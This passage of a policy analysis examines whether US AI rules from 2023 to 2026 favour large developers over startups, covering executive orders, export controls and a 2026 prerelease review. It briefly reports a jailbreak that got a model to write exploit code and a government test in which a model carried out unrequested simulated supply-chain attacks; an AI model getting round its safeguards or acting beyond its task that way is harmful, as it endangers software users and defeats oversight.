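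A cartel between Anthropic and OpenAI could help startups. If the two companies agreed to slow down and nobody else was bound, smaller developers would find it easier to catch up, though customers would wait longer for better models. Startups would be at greater risk from a law that extended the limit to everyone, or from evaluators with the power to hold back a company that was still behind. Sacks objected to giving evaluators this role when he told the two companies not to demand that their evaluators "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". Amodei's proposals of November 2026 cover frontier developers, so the number of rivals they reached would depend on the definition of "frontier".

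### The evaluators

Sacks also denied that METR, the organization that investigated the Hugging Face attack, was independent of Anthropic. The objection matters because an evaluator with an employee's access would see a company's secrets and might influence when the company could release a model. An evaluator that favoured one developer could therefore do a lot of damage to the others.

METR's best-known investigation concerned OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, a case in which a bias towards Anthropic would do the most harm. OpenAI also traced the attack to its own agents, so the main finding doesn't depend on METR alone. One accurate investigation doesn't guarantee that METR would treat a future startup fairly, but it is better evidence than a general suspicion of bias.

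An evaluator's independence depends more on the rules than on any organization's good character. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator, and can replace it after a bad report, has too much influence over it. Amodei's June proposal reduces this problem by having either a government agency or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects do the testing. Private bodies could still be lenient, like the certifiers in Ball's plan, and a government agency might favour companies the president liked.

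Voluntary access for evaluators has already run into difficulty. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting evaluators but says neither has given them an employee's full access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A startup would have the same worry, perhaps with more reason, if its evaluator also worked inside its largest competitors.

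### From benefit to motive

The American Conservative concedes that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions, then asks who benefits. That's a fair question, but knowing who benefits can't establish his motive. The same reasoning would show that Andreessen and Horowitz care only about their investments, because they benefit from weak regulation. It would also apply to Sacks, a venture capitalist.

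A company's support for a rule that would help it is weak evidence that it mainly wants to exclude rivals, because a company sincerely worried about safety might support the same rule. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that the company's main motive is exclusion. A company with that motive might support the rule 90% of the time, and a sincerely worried company 60% of the time. The company's support should then raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). If the company also asks lawmakers to exempt small developers, which perhaps 30% of excluders and 80% of sincere companies would do, the estimate falls to 36%. The percentages assumed for each type of company are guesses.

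A company's sacrifices are more informative about its motives. In a list that Mowshowitz summarizes, Amodei says Anthropic's include aggressive filtering of biological information, the delayed release of its Mythos model, a clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei concedes that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each choice. Mowshowitz agrees that they were sacrifices but thinks other considerations sometimes forced Anthropic to make them.

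On the other side, Calvin pointed to Anthropic's $500 billion in deals for computing and its heavy spending on automating AI research. He also noted that it had dropped its promise to slow down alone if it couldn't show that a model was safe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself while Anthropic is winning the race. His objection doesn't depend on motive. A sincere executive who believes that his company is the safest may be harder to argue with than a cynical one, and can do as much harm to competition.

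Liability is a better test, because Sacks made a specific prediction about it. He said the companies wanted an approval process that would replace product liability, which could cost them enormous sums after a serious cyberattack. Amodei rejected any such trade in the principles for legislation he set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that a company that complied with the new rules should still be responsible for harm it caused through lack of reasonable care. He also said that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, which is hard to reconcile with the draft bill that had leaked about a month earlier. Sacks will have been right about liability if Anthropic's lobbyists support a bill with a liability shield, and wrong if they ask Congress for what the essay proposes.

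The reaction of other incumbents also gives some reason to doubt the cartel charge. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and companies that expected large profits from the rules would presumably have been keener. Other critics thought the proposals too weak, and Representative Greg Casar repeated his call for a ban on AI that people can't control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Hashim, in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, had already argued that timid proposals make warnings like Amodei's easy to dismiss as an attempt to shape regulation.

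Regulatory capture would be easier to recognize in the details of a bill than in an essay. A company that wanted to exclude rivals would press for duties with high fixed costs and low thresholds, approval without deadlines, and exemptions for models already on sale, like the exemption Philip Morris got for its cigarettes. It would oppose public money for testing small developers' models, since that would reduce the rule's harm to competition without weakening it. A company sincerely worried about safety would accept such help for its rivals, and would keep supporting the rule even if it lost its lead and the rule came to benefit a competitor.

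By these standards, the evidence that Anthropic plans to exclude startups is weak, since its main proposals exempt them, though its stance on distillation deserves watching. The best evidence against OpenAI is still its 2023 licensing proposal, which it later abandoned. The stronger criticism of both companies is that they want to help design the rules that will govern them, though a company sincerely concerned about safety may want this too. Internal messages about competitors would be better evidence of motive than public statements. The *Buist* plaintiffs have quoted none so far, but they could demand them if a judge lets the case go ahead.

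## Federal rules from 2023 to 2025 and their effect on startups

The Biden administration produced three documents that bear directly on who may build advanced AI: an executive order in October 2023, a report on open weights in July 2024, and an export rule issued a week before the administration left office. If officials planned to confine AI to two or three companies, the first steps should appear in one of these documents.

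### What the executive order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages and covers visas, patents, health care and much else. The duties on AI developers take up part of one section, 4.2.

Biden based those duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Presidents have mostly used it to make factories fill government orders first, but it also lets them demand information from industry, which is all Section 4.2 used it for. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A president can't give himself powers that Congress hasn't granted, so an executive order would have been a poor way to set up the licensing agency that Altman had requested from the Senate five months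 earlier.

Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defines this as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Each company had to report three things:

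- the training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work from spies and hackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were protecting them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response

Until the government's standards agency published guidance on testing, the last duty only required companies to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, hacking, manipulation and self-replication. On a plain reading, a company that had run no such tests had no results to hand over.

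The order also set interim thresholds, which Commerce could change. The costs below use the earlier round figure of $2 per chip-hour and an assumed price of $30,000 per chip for the cluster.

| What triggered a report | Threshold | Rough cost of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10^26 FLOP | $140 million |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 FLOP | $140,000 |
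| Owning a computing cluster | 10^20 operations a second at peak, in one data centre with fast networking | $3 billion |

The reporting threshold for general models was high. Outside estimates put the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Biden signed the order, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The order had no exemption for small companies, so a startup with enough money to cross the threshold would also have had to report.

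The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and a small company or a university could reach it, so the order could burden startups, though only with paperwork. EvolutionaryScale, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, used about 10^24 FLOP to train its protein model ESM3, announced in June 2024. That was ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. Smaller laboratories may have been unsure whether the duty covered them, since the order's definition of a covered model starts at tens of billions of parameters, while its interim thresholds apply to "any model" above them.

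The cluster rule required companies, individuals and other organizations to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to qualify, or about half as many if Commerce counted the chip's faster, less precise operations. The cluster's owner had to report it, so a startup that only rented chips did not.

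The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreigner who used their chips to train a very large model, and to make sure that foreign resellers checked their customers' identities. The cost of these checks would have burdened smaller cloud companies more than Amazon or Microsoft, although Commerce could exempt resellers that followed good security practices.

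None of these duties required a developer to wait for permission. Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or block a release, and the order set no test that a model had to pass. A company could tell the government that its next model was very good at hacking, describe its precautions, and proceed.

### The one-day estimate

The only available estimate of how much work the safety-test duty required comes from Buchanan, who said on The Ezra Klein Show that some chief executives put it at "one day of employee work". The estimate is second-hand, and Buchanan did not name the executives or say how they had worked it out. He was also defending a policy he had helped to make.

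The estimate also covers only the sharing of test results, not the reports on training plans and security. It came from the heads of companies that already had staff to run such tests. A startup testing for the first time would need longer, mostly to run the tests.

Even if the figure is badly wrong, the cost of reporting was trivial for developers of large general models, though possibly serious for a few small biology companies. If a day of a skilled employee's time costs $2,000, that is about 0.001% of the cost of a $140 million training run. If the true cost was a hundred times higher, it would be $200,000, or about 0.14%. For a biology startup just above the lower threshold, $200,000 would be more than the $140,000 it spent on training.

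### Help for small companies

Much of the order dealt with competition. Its principles called for a fair and open market in which "small developers and entrepreneurs can continue to drive innovation", and listed chips, computing power, cloud storage and data as assets that dominant companies might use against rivals. Section 5.3 directed every agency that made AI policy to promote competition where the law allowed, and encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers for the same purpose.

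The Commerce Department was to open the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research body funded under the CHIPS Act, to startups and, where it could, give small companies more access to equipment, data and chip designs. The Small Business Administration was to favour AI projects in its existing programmes and set aside up to $2 million in prize money for accelerators, which train and advise young companies.

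These clauses were weaker than the reporting duties because they often required agencies only to consider or prioritize something. The $2 million would pay for less than 2% of one training run at the general threshold, and most of the help would have gone to companies that use AI or make chips, not to those that train frontier models. Still, officials who wanted only two or three companies to develop frontier AI would probably have had little reason to tell the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to protect the others, even if the section was mostly symbolic.

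The National AI Research Resource addressed the price of computing more directly. The order gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to start a pilot that would give researchers pooled computing, data, models and training from government and industry. The foundation launched it in January 2024 with ten other agencies and 25 outside partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

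The pilot was meant mainly for academic researchers, so it did little for a startup that wanted to compete with OpenAI. It was also much smaller than the full resource its planners wanted. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on that over six years, but Congress had not provided the money. The pilot also relied partly on gifts from the incumbents. Still, the government wouldn't have been lending computers to universities if it wanted to keep AI research inside a few companies.

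### The report on open weights

Section 4.6 of the order required the Commerce Department to study open-weight models and report to the president within 270 days. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency, handled the study. It requested public comments in February 2024 and received 332. The agency was still working on its report when Andreessen and Horowitz visited the White House that May.

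NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considered three approaches: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring, finding too little evidence either to conclude that restrictions were warranted or to rule them out for the future.

Their method somewhat favoured openness because it looked at marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other technology. If a search engine gives someone the same dangerous instructions as an open-weight model, the model adds little risk. Under this test, supporters of a restriction have to show that it would remove a danger that would not exist without open weights.

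The report also listed taking control of the market away from "a few large AI developers" as a benefit of open weights. A fact sheet from the NTIA (2024) added that open-weight models make AI tools available to small companies, researchers and nonprofits.

Law firms, including Akin in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), read the NTIA's report as a decision against restrictions. That was right for the time being, but the agency also recommended that the government collect evidence, by compelling audits if appropriate, and measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones. If the risks grew, officials could then restrict access to models. The agency admitted that proof of danger might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model. A later administration could have used that admission to justify acting early.

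### Signs that the rules might tighten

The rules in force were mild, so the case for Andreessen's account depends on what the administration was preparing. The reporting thresholds were the easiest to change. The Commerce Department was supposed to update them regularly, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the head of national intelligence. If it had cut the general threshold to 10^24 FLOP, a company spending about $1.4 million on training would have had to report. That would have covered many startups, but they would not have had to apply for licences.

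Section 4.4 of the order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of such models. The department's report is dated 26 April 2024, shortly before the investors' trip. Officials were therefore thinking in May about controls on training and publishing some models. But the order didn't require the president to adopt the recommendations, and the section concerned dangerous abilities, not the number of companies.

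In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule, which it never finished, to make the reports quarterly. A company would have had to report if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or to acquire a large enough cluster, and officials could have sent follow-up questions with a deadline for answers. Regular reports would have taken more than a single day's work. But Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies crossed the thresholds, and its proposal slightly narrowed the rule by raising the networking speed at which a cluster counted from 100 to 300 gigabits a second.

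Buchanan's account does not rule out stricter rules in a second term. He told Klein that the administration had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. The AI Safety Institute, which it created to test models, relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. Reports and testing staff would be as useful to a later government that wanted to require licences as to one that only wanted to anticipate developments.

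### How the diffusion rule favoured large cloud companies

On 13 January 2025 Commerce's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule on the worldwide spread, or "diffusion", of AI chips and models. It went much further than the executive order by requiring permission, though only for exports. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explained that officials wanted to stop smuggling, keep advanced AI away from hostile countries and have the world's AI run on American technology.

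*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, sets out the security argument. Cloud companies choose sites for cheap power and generous incentives, and each new data centre abroad is another place from which chips might reach China. Officials could manage this risk more easily by approving the operators than by checking every shipment.

The rule favoured large operators through a series of steps.

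1. Every export of advanced chips, to anywhere in the world, started out needing a licence, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains. The later steps were exceptions.
2. Buyers in 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, were free of the restrictions. Hostile countries were almost entirely shut out. The countries in between, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, faced limits.
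3. An order of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence in those middle countries and did not count towards any limit. This was enough for a university or hospital, but not for training a frontier model.
4. Larger buyers without special status shared a limit of 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if their government signed a security agreement with Washington.
5. A company from the United States or a close ally could apply for "universal" approved status. It could then build data centres in most of the world under one authorization, without counting against the countries' limits.
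6. In return it had to meet security standards and spread its computing in fixed proportions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it had to keep at least half on American soil, and could put no more than a quarter outside the allied countries and no more than 7% in any one middle country.

The last step matters most, because it let companies with more chips put more of them in a given country. A company with 2 million chips and universal status could put 140,000 in India (7% of its total), nearly three times the 50,000-chip limit that all the unapproved buyers there would share. A company with 10,000 chips and the same status could put 700 there, fewer than the 1,700 anyone could order under the small-order exemption. A company needed about 24,000 chips before 7% of its total exceeded that exemption, and about 714,000 before it exceeded the country limit.

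Officials seem to have had very large companies in mind. The White House expected the 7% allowance to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. If that meant 200,000 chips in one country, the company would own nearly 3 million in total. If the 200,000 were instead spread across all the middle countries, the company would still own at least 800,000, because it could keep no more than a quarter of its chips there. Carnegie cites Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies the status suited, and all three either build frontier models or fund companies that do.

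Smaller operators had another option, called "national" status. The White House said that companies from any country that wasn't hostile could seek it, and that it allowed the equivalent of 320,000 chips over two years regardless of how many they already owned. But the summary on JD Supra describes it as a status only for companies from outside the allied group. If the White House's description is right, a young American cloud company could have avoided the percentages. It would still have had to pay for the same security as Microsoft, and Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* criticized the criteria for granting universal status as unclear. Unclear criteria are more of a problem for a company without a large legal department.

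The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). A startup that wanted to run such a model in Brazil, to give customers there faster answers, would have needed a secure site that the government accepted. The simplest choice would have been to rent one from an approved cloud company, which would have given the large cloud companies some power over a startup that competed with them. The startup could instead have served Brazil from a data centre in Texas, since answering questions over the internet doesn't send the weights abroad.

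Open weights were exempt, and the White House said the rule did not inhibit their publication. A developer could therefore post a model for anyone to download but needed a licence to store the same model privately in Brazil. The exemption is strong evidence that the rule was not meant to end the release of open models.

### Who stood to lose

The rule did not limit how many chips an American startup could use at home. It might have helped those startups, because approved companies had to keep half their computing in the United States, where startups could rent it. It would probably have hurt cloud startups that wanted to expand abroad and AI companies in the middle countries. A developer in Tel Aviv or Bangalore that needed 20,000 chips would have had to get a licence under its country's limit, meet the security standards for national status, or rent from an approved operator, probably an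 American one.

Brookings predicted that the limits would make computing scarce around the world. Scarcity would have raised the price of renting computing power outside the allied countries, and small developers would have suffered most because they rent a larger share of what they use. In the United States, rental prices might have fallen if chips that companies couldn't export had ended up there.

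Some of the companies that seemed to benefit from the rule objected to it. In February 2025, Microsoft publicly asked the Trump administration to remove the limits on the middle countries, where it was building data centres. Oracle, another large cloud company, attacked the rule before Commerce issued it. Their opposition makes it unlikely that the cloud industry as a whole had asked for the rule, though a company can dislike a limit on itself and still gain from a tighter limit on its rivals.

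Andreessen's critics rarely mention this rule, but it fits parts of his story well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the great benefits of advanced models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions", which is close to saying that powerful AI belongs with approved companies. The White House said the rule followed ten months of talks with industry, Congress and allies, so work on it had begun by about March 2024. If an official told the investors in May 2024 about a plan for trusted operators under government security rules, they could have taken it for a plan to pick winners. This is only a guess, and neither man has mentioned export controls in his account of the meetings.

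### The reversals of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as one of many revocations in a single order (citation in Counsel Stack). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to write an AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

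The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duties, and the proposal for quarterly reports lapsed too. This probably affected few startups, because few had anything to report. It helped a handful of biology companies slightly and the largest developers slightly more.

The diffusion rule survived the revocation because it rested on a separate 2018 export-control law. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but two days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau also promised a formal notice of withdrawal and a replacement. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule*. No company ever had to comply with the rule's limits, so there are no data on whether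 it would have helped the large cloud companies, and the argument that it would have rests entirely on its text.

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan praised open-weight models partly because startups can build on them without depending on the developer of a closed model, and said developers should decide whether to publish their weights. It noted that companies often had to sign long contracts with large cloud providers to get enough computing power, and proposed improving the financial market for computing power so that startups and academics could buy it more flexibly. It also aimed to increase the use of open models by small businesses.

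The plan was friendlier in tone to startups than Biden's order, and it dropped the reporting duties. But it kept the research resource pilot that Biden had started, and it promised federal testing of frontier models for national security risks. The two administrations differed less in their policies on open weights than in their rhetoric. Biden's officials declined to restrict open weights for lack of evidence, and Trump's officials encouraged them, so developers could publish whatever they liked under both. The plan only made recommendations to agencies, so it didn't entitle startups to cheap computing.

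### Which kind of restriction each measure was

Set against the five meanings of "restrict", the measures fall out as follows.

| Measure | Needed permission? | Kind of restriction | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on general models and large clusters | No | In practice, a duty only on large developers and cluster owners | Revoked January 2025 |
| Reports on biological models | No | A uniform duty that could weigh more on small firms | Revoked January 2025 |
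| Quarterly reporting proposal | No | In practice, a duty only on large developers and cluster owners | Never finished |
| Competition clauses and research resource pilot | No | None; they aimed to lower the cost of entry | Clauses revoked; pilot continued |
| Report on open weights | No | None, with later limits left open | Advice only |
| Diffusion rule on chips | Yes, for many exports | A licence easier for large firms to use, and possibly dearer computing abroad | Withdrawn before companies had to comply |
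| Diffusion rule on closed weights | Yes, for many exports | A licence for the largest closed models | Withdrawn before companies had to comply |
| AI Action Plan | No | None; it aimed to lower the cost of entry | Advice to agencies |

None of the measures banned small developers. The reporting rules come closest to the arrangement Altman says he favours, in which safety duties fall on a few companies and everyone else is free to build. The rules applied to developers based on computing power, not revenue, so a startup with enough computing power would have had to file reports too.

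The diffusion rule is the only federal rule from this period that would have given large companies a privilege most small ones couldn't use. It is evidence that the Biden administration was willing to favour big, approved operators when it thought national security required it. But the privilege applied only to putting chips in countries outside a circle of close allies. At any point in the Biden administration, a founder in San Francisco who could pay for 30,000 chips in Texas could have trained a frontier model on them without asking the government for permission.

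## Federal control over frontier models in 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the reporting requirements Biden had imposed on AI developers. Sixteen months later, he signed an order that set up government tests of new models before release. Ten days after that, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models, a step no earlier administration had taken.

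### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organizations, which used it for defence under a programme called Project Glasswing. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) names OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as another model that changed officials' minds.

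Officials were worried about hacking, and the review they designed tests only for that. Under Biden's order, the government had also asked developers about biological weapons, manipulation and self-replication.

Trump's officials consulted at least three of the leading laboratories in advance. Tom's Hardware reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring, and that an early, unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that it had worked closely with the government on the new approach for ten weeks, or since late April. Biden's order, by contrast, had taken the leading laboratories by surprise, if Buchanan's account is right.

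Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May, but he postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him. The order Trump signed on 2 June gave the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the May draft.

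The cut from 90 days to 30 was worth a lot to any developer, and relatively more to a small one. A startup that spends $10 million a month and has no other model to sell would use up $30 million of its investors' money in a 90-day wait before its new model earned anything, compared with $10 million in a 30-day wait. An incumbent would also lose sales while it waited. Startups and incumbents both wanted a shorter wait, so the telephone calls are poor evidence of who influences the president.

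### How the review works

The order's text, which the White House published, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build the following procedure.

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
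3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The government has to protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to use the model early.
5. The developer releases the model more widely, whenever it likes. The order sets no test that a model must pass, and it gives officials no power to refuse.

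The 30-day period comes before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait considerably longer. If the partners then have exclusive access for two weeks, the total delay is about 44 days.

The threshold depends on a model's ability to hack, whereas the reporting requirements under Biden depended on computing power. A startup's fairly small model trained to find software flaws might therefore be covered, while a much larger model that was bad at hacking might not. A developer can calculate its training compute before it starts, but not its model's score on a secret test. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that officials publish the threshold and keep the tests classified. Under American export rules for encryption, any company could similarly look up the permitted key length.

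The White House defends the review as help for the people who protect computer systems. Its *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists its aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The order also created a clearinghouse, run by the Treasury with industry volunteers, to check newly found software flaws and distribute fixes. This is a sensible answer to a model like Mythos, because somebody has to tell thousands of software makers about their flaws, and a rural hospital needs time to install patches before criminals have a similar model.

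Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group of major software and AI developers, welcomed the order's voluntary approach in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). Lawyers were less sure how voluntary it would be. Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but noted the extent of the permanent structures it creates. Mondaq predicted that developers might find participation close to compulsory, since staying out would risk their reputation and invite scrutiny from security agencies.

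### The limits of the no-licensing clause

Under the final clause of Section 3 of the order, nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. The clause covers only Section 3, though it reassured people who worried about licences.

It prevents officials from using Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. It doesn't forbid them to require one under another law, and a later section preserves the powers Congress has already given agencies. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company that thought the review had become compulsory couldn't sue officials for breaking the president's promise.

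On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence under a different law.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had signed the "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip companies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this one required a licence before any foreign person,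 anywhere in the world, could access either model. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

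Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The export controls therefore explain the suspension of Fable 5, but only partly explain why Americans also lost access. A company that already knew its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, but few consumer services have that information, and the order took effect immediately.

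The dates are well documented:

- **9 June:** Anthropic releases both models.
- **12 June:** Commerce imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic suspends access.
- **26 June:** A second letter exempts "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only.
- **30 June:** Commerce withdraws the controls. Lutnick's letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), states that a licence is "no longer required".
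- **1 July:** Anthropic restores access to Fable 5.

The controls lasted 18 days. Customers were without Fable 5 for about 19, which is the figure that De Mooy uses.

Lutnick's letter relied on a new legal theory, that the answers customers abroad receive from a model in the United States are exports. Biden's diffusion rule had controlled the export of weights but not these answers, and Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power.

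Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to have the letter struck down, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Because the department withdrew the controls so soon, the courts may never decide whether it could impose them.

### The quarrel over the jailbreak

The trouble started with a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. The government learned of the researchers' report, and accounts differ widely on how serious the jailbreak was.

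Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says that the technique got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When the company tried the same tasks on other models, even its small Haiku 4.5 could write that code, as could Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model.

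If Anthropic's tests are right, the controls took a product away from Americans while the same ability remained on sale in China. The company had a strong incentive to play the problem down. It reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both its old and new safeguards very strong, but the Commerce Department did not publish its letter or its evidence at the time.

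The administration attributed the controls more to Anthropic's conduct than to the flaw. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to them. According to officials, Anthropic dismissed their first warnings and said that Amodei was at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company said that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that officials had demanded it take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving any details. All of these people spoke anonymously, so it is hard to know whom to believe.

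Officials at the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House felt that Anthropic could have avoided the controls if it had engaged more deeply. That is an odd reason for an export control, which is supposed to depend on what a technology can do and who might get it. It can be defended on the grounds that a developer that won't fix an urgent flaw is part of the danger, and that regulators in most industries are more lenient with companies that cooperate.

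Anthropic got its models back by making changes and promises. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that this blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The conditions included a promise to look for and deal with security problems proactively, according to DW, which cited a letter that Reuters had seen.

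Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work beside the testers, advance copies of its threat reports and a "significant compute allocation". A company with tens of thousands of chips can afford to lend some, but doing so would be expensive for a startup that rents every chip it uses. Officials may well come to expect a similar allocation from the next company in trouble.

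A startup would also have been less likely to survive the suspension. Anthropic could still sell its other models, but a company with only one model would have lost all its revenue for 19 days, about 5% of a year's sales, and probably some customers permanently.

### OpenAI's releases

On the day Commerce partly exempted Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners" first. It had shown the government what the models could do, and officials had asked for the limited release. OpenAI gave officials the partners' names and called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

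The wider release followed about two weeks later. OpenAI had received a request and Anthropic an order, but a customer who wanted the newest model would have noticed little difference. Officials had shut down Anthropic's best model two weeks before they made the request to OpenAI, which presumably took that into account. De Mooy thinks the labs probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

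The choice of partners also affects competition among customers. If two young security companies sell tools for finding software flaws and only one gets early access to the best model, that company can find flaws its rival can't. The government helped choose the partners and has not published the criteria.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a month after officials finished the review framework. The company had just classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking in *Path to Astra* (2026), and it initially gave access to a limited set of organizations. Outsiders can't tell how much of this caution was OpenAI's own and how much the government had requested. Britain's AI Security Institute was more open about its own tests. With OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to The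 Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute evidently thought it could publish such a result without helping attackers.

### A secret framework

Companies had hoped the finished framework would settle what officials wanted. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the open questions: what the review involved, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the process was really voluntary. An official confirmed in early August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House then decided not to publish it.

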